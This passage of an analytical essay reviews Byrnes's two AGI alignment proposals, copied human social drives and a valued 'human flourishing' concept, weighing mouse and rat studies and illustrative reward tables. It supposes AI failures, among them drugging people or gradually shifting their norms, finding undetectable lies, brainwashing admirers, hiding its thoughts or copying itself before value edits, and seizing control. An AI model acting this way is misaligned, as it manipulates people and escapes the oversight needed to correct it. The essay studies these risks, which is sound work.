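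*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* supports part of this view, arguing that approval and disapproval have acted as reward and punishment since early in human history, and that norms spread as a result. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes opposes the theory that people inherit mental mechanisms specialised for rules, and offers an account based on cultural evolution. The drive Byrnes proposes isn't specialised for rules either, so he and Heyes may disagree less than it appears. But the more culture contributes to norms, the less an engineer can achieve by copying the drive alone.

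Another critic believes that people learn most of the morality that matters for AI by building predictive models of their culture. Byrnes answers that people absorb a culture because innate drives make them want to.

### Cells for parenting and company

The best evidence that the hypothalamus contains social drives comes from mice. Virgin male mice usually attack pups, while mothers and fathers usually care for them. In 2014 Zheng Wu and colleagues identified cells in the medial preoptic area, part of the hypothalamus and its surroundings, that were active when mice of either sex cared for pups. Destroying these cells severely impaired parental care. Activating them with light in virgin males made the mice less aggressive and led them to groom the pups.

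Ding Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the need for company in mice. Mice that have been alone seek more contact when they meet other mice again, much as hungry mice eat more. They found two groups of cells in the same part of the brain. One is active during isolation and promotes the search for company, and the other is active during the reunion and reflects having had enough. The mice had to touch other mice to satisfy the need.

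These experiments make it plausible that small groups of innately specified cells control social motives. But a mouse can groom a pup because of its smell, and seek company because touch is pleasant, without representing how the other animal feels. Byrnes assigns loneliness to a different circuit from compassion, so Liu's study doesn't directly support his circuit. The location of the cells in Liu's study is suggestive, though, because Byrnes had guessed that the "thinking of a person" signal might come from cells in the medial preoptic hypothalamus.

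Rats provide evidence closer to compassion. Some studies found that rats will choose the arm of a maze that benefits another rat, or release a trapped rat. In a 2014 experiment by Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues, rats freed strangers of their own strain, but freed strangers of another strain only if they had lived with a rat of that strain. Rats raised from birth with another strain later helped rats of that strain but not of their own. If the rats had an innate drive to help, it must therefore have depended on learning to determine which rats to help.

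Byrnes points out that even this doesn't require his circuit. Rats might squeak in a certain way when they are happy, and other rats might find the squeak rewarding. A rat's behavior at a cage door doesn't show that it cares about a stranger it will never hear, whereas people sometimes give money to strangers in other countries.

### Intelligent people without compassion

Byrnes cites psychopathy, which he usually calls sociopathy, as evidence that intelligence and an accurate model of other people aren't enough to produce compassion. Some people understand others well enough to manipulate them but feel little concern for them. A machine could likewise understand our feelings perfectly without caring about them.

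In his model, the explanation may be low arousal. He suspects, with low confidence, that many people popularly called sociopaths react very weakly to others. In the formula above, an arousal of 0.05 would change the reaction to the unhappy boss from −0.72 to −0.04. Such a person could predict the boss's feelings as well as anyone but would have almost no motive to improve them.

The argument refutes the view that intelligence guarantees kindness, but it is weaker evidence that the missing ingredient is innate. A reader of *Social drives 2* described having overwhelming emotions as a child, suppressing them for years, and now feeling little for others despite a strong need for them to like her. Byrnes found the story plausible but wondered why it didn't happen to more people. If her account is right, someone can start with strong reactions and learn to shut them off. Engineers might likewise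 install the right drive and still end up with a machine that lacks compassion.

A follower of Kant could also reply that people with psychopathy reason badly about what they ought to do, even if they are clever in other ways. The argument from psychopathy doesn't refute this reply, because it leaves open what counts as intelligence. Still, an engineer who knows only how to build a good planner would be unwise to assume that the planner will also reason well about what it ought to do.

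### Copying the drives into a machine

In a later essay, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says he would give a machine some human social drives but leave out the two kinds of reward that involve enemies, perhaps by making the friendship value always positive. His reservation is that a machine without any spite might have trouble recognising spite in people, if it has to use its own feelings to recognise theirs.

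The machine would need concepts of human emotions that the reward function could recognise. Engineers could give it emotions of its own and copy the brain's method of labelling them, or they could let it watch people, perhaps in online videos, and search its world model for the concepts it has formed. Byrnes leans towards the second option. The machine would also need to talk to people, since it can't get approval from a video. Engineers could use ordinary image recognition to control whose approval counts.

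A machine with only sympathy reward would try to maximise pleasure, and might treat people like the drugged, grateful patients Byrnes imagined for LeCun's robot. Byrnes hopes that approval reward would prevent this by making the machine proud to respect people's wishes. The invented numbers below illustrate why the balance between the two rewards matters. Each plan's score is *s* times the pleasure it brings, plus the pride the machine takes in it.

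| Plan | Pleasure | Pride | Score when *s* = 0.3 | Score when *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help people do what they want | 2 | 5 | 5.6 | 7 |
| Drug everyone now | 10 | −5 | −2 | 5 |
| Slowly change norms until people ask for the drug | 9 | 2 | 4.7 | 11 |

At *s* = 1, pride is strong enough to stop the machine from drugging people by force, but not to stop it from changing their norms first. Byrnes takes this sort of outcome seriously, but answers that a machine with foresight would notice what it was doing to people's norms and disapprove. If this disapproval lowered its pride in the third plan from 2 to −3, the plan's score would fall to 6, and the machine would go back to helping people do what they want.

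Byrnes also argues that some intermediate strength of sympathy must work, because very weak sympathy does nothing and very strong sympathy overwhelms everything else. This doesn't follow, because the safe range might be very narrow or might disappear when the machine thinks of a new plan. He concedes that the argument isn't conclusive and that nobody knows the right strength.

### Kindness without equals

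Human kindness developed among people of roughly similar power, who could catch and shame one another. Byrnes debates with himself whether kindness would survive in a machine far more powerful than anyone around it.

His pessimistic argument starts with his own honesty. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines somebody catching him and feels ashamed. A superintelligent machine could find lies that nobody would ever discover, so the thought of being caught might no longer occur to it. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it. People with unchecked power over others often behave badly, and so do people cut off from society.

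His optimistic side replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. Nobody can brainwash a cartoon character, so this desire gives a machine no reason to seize power. Byrnes adds that he worries about getting caught even in lies that wouldn't upset anyone, yet he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them when he is confident he is right. He concludes that pride in his honesty matters more to him than fear of other people's reactions.

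Byrnes also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed fairly sane and humble while holding great power in Singapore for decades. But he notes that Lee's power was never absolute. We can learn little from Lee's example about a machine that no colleague, court or foreign government could restrain.

Byrnes concludes that some virtues could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if engineers set up the machine's motives in a particular way. Caution alone would not be enough, because a cautious machine could wait until it had a plan that was almost certain to succeed.

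### Attaching value to a learned concept

The other proposal does not require reconstructing human social drives. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* starts from how admiration can change what someone values. Suppose the coolest person you know tells you the moon is wonderful, and you become a devoted fan of it. You might collect moon-themed cards or apply to become an astronaut. Byrnes thinks this happens because your brain now gives the concept of the moon a high valence, which affects every thought that includes it.

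He suggests that engineers do something similar to an AGI:

1. Train the AGI until it has learned the concept of human flourishing, which it needs in order to understand what people mean by the words.
2. Find the pattern of activity that represents the concept. A simple method would be to see which artificial neurons are active when a character in a video says "human flourishing".
3. Study when else these neurons are active and what they connect to, in case they represent something different.
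4. Give the pattern a very high valence, and perhaps set the valence of everything else to zero.

Byrnes says he doesn't know what the AGI would do next. In 2023 he had no strong reason to expect the plan to succeed or to fail. He defines success as a future much better than the present, and he has no plan for reaching the best possible one.

The timing is difficult because the engineers must edit the AGI's values after it understands the concept but before it is both able and willing to hide its thoughts or copy itself elsewhere. Byrnes hopes there will be a gap between these two stages. Keeping the AGI isolated, or having it only watch and predict at first, might make the gap longer.

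Setting the value of everything else to zero also causes problems. An AGI that didn't care about its battery could in principle still recharge it, since "recharge, and so help people flourish" includes the valued concept, but to act efficiently it would probably need to value useful habits directly. Byrnes suggests letting it learn to value these habits through their connection with flourishing. He expects it to value them less than flourishing, but can't rule out that it will later decide the habits matter more.

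### When the concept is vague or changes

As a simple model, Byrnes treats the valence of a thought as roughly a weighted average of the valences of its parts. Suppose the concept of human flourishing has a valence of 10 and every other concept has a valence of 0. If human flourishing makes up 60% of the AGI's thought about building a hospital, that thought gets a valence of 6.

Suppose the AGI considers moving everyone's mind into a computer. If it mainly associates flourishing with joy and friendship, the concept might make up 80% of the thought, giving the thought a valence of 8. If it mainly associates flourishing with healthy bodies and children playing outdoors, the figure might be 20% and the valence 2. The engineers would have chosen the same two words and the same number in both cases. Byrnes agrees that such an AGI might stop people from changing themselves because the result would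 no longer resemble *human* flourishing.

Learning can change the concept too. Today, contentment and achievement often go together, so one pattern could represent both, and the engineers could give it a value without choosing between them. If the AGI then invents a drug that makes people content but removes their ambition, it has to decide which of the two it cares about. Byrnes says the engineers would have no control over that decision.

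The engineers might also select the wrong pattern. Neurons that are active when someone in a video says "human flourishing" might represent a person saying the words rather than the concept. An AGI that valued this pattern could fill the world with such videos. Byrnes thinks it would be particularly important for the AGI to understand that videos aren't real, and that this might require some training in a robot body.

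In his discussion of the moon, Byrnes argued that a planner won't deceive itself about what it values. The reader who doubted this gave examples of people who deceive themselves in this way. Some bodybuilders inject an oil called synthol, which makes their arms look bigger without adding muscle. Some people who value peace in their families avoid every argument, which leaves the conflicts unresolved. Pointing out the problem may not help, because they judge the criticism by the shallow value they already have. An AGI with a shallow concept of flourishing might reject a better one for the same reason.

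Byrnes chose flourishing over obedience because engineers could more easily find the pattern for it in the AGI. The AGI can see other people flourish in a video, but to find the pattern for "I am being sincerely helpful", engineers would have to catch the AGI being sincerely helpful, and they couldn't tell from its actions whether it was sincere. He also avoided more philosophical targets, such as what humanity would want if it knew more, because he couldn't say what situations would match them. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he still doesn't know how to install a complicated goal like that, and he thinks engineers would have a better chance with goals that are simple, concrete or related to people's feelings.

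### What engineers would need to know and test

Both proposals need tools for reading a machine's world model. The need is obvious for the concept plan, but engineers who copy social drives will also have to identify the right patterns if they find the machine's concepts of emotion by inspection, as Byrnes is inclined to do.

| | Copied social drives | A valued concept |
|---|---|---|
| What engineers must know | How the human drives work, and which to change or leave out | Which pattern represents the intended concept |
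| What they could test early | Whether the machine recognises people and their emotions correctly | Which real and imagined situations activate the pattern |
| What they could not safely test | How the machine behaves once nobody can restrain it | How it reinterprets the concept after inventing new technology |
| Likely failures | Flattery, forced happiness or concern for the wrong beings | Devotion to a narrow or distorted version of the concept |
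| Closest precedent | Human beings, both kind and cruel | None among people or animals |

The concept plan needs less neuroscience, and engineers could try it on small systems once they could reliably find and edit concepts. The main argument for social drives is that we already know a good deal about how people with these drives behave, including how they go wrong. No one has observed a creature whose only basic value is a concept someone else selected.

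Both proposals also face a dilemma between over-sculpting, where a machine's desires keep adjusting to a flawed reward, and under-sculpting, where they stop adjusting while its ideas change. Byrnes used to reject each idea for AI alignment because it had one problem or the other. He now thinks both problems are unavoidable and that human societies face them too. If he has to choose, he mostly prefers to let the desires keep adjusting. He relies on the machine's foresight to protect its existing values, which would help only if those values were good.

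In the same essay, Byrnes says he knows of two broad approaches to alignment. One uses human social drives, and he says he is "much more pessimistic" about the other. He doesn't discuss the other approach further, so his remark isn't specifically about the 2023 plan.

### A field of reward function design

Byrnes thinks far too few people work on this question. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he says that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to get more of it. Yet a small change in the reward can completely change what an agent does. For example, a board-game agent will become an expert at losing if its programmers swap the +1 for winning and the −1 for losing.

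He wants researchers to study the brain's reward function and to invent new kinds for machines. He says his hypotheses about the brain need experimental data, especially maps of the connections between neurons. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a research roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, also lists working out the brain's loss functions, the quantities it learns to reduce, among the ways neuroscience could make AI safer. The possible safety benefit makes the research worth doing, but it doesn't establish that a machine with a copied drive would be kind.

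Byrnes told a reader that the field would also include existing work on curiosity, inverse reinforcement learning (in which a machine infers a reward function from someone's behaviour) and other topics. Another reader saw a use for the field in today's language models, since some developers already have one model judge another's answers against written principles and turn the judgement into a reward.

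A critic quoted in the same discussion doubts that any reward function could be enough. The critic expects extreme results if a very capable agent tries hard to maximise a single number in an open-ended world, however well designed that number is. Engineers would also have to consider the agent's early training, the limits on what it can do, and tools for reading its thoughts. Byrnes's two proposals already use some of these, so the criticism applies most strongly to a reward based only on visible behaviour.

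Byrnes currently favours a machine that wants to find the truth about the dangers of AI and tell people, even when they don't want to hear it. He would give it modified social drives and a strong dislike of confusion. A machine that enjoys understanding things might come to take pride in explaining them honestly, much as a man who loves the taste of wine comes to admire other wine lovers and ends up proud of being a connoisseur. Byrnes explains his own temperament the same way, and he acknowledges that familiarity may be part of the proposal's appeal.

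He expects this plan to fail too, but thinks the alternatives are worse. The machine might tell people what they want to hear, or care so much about the future that it takes control. Even if it gave good advice, people might ignore it.
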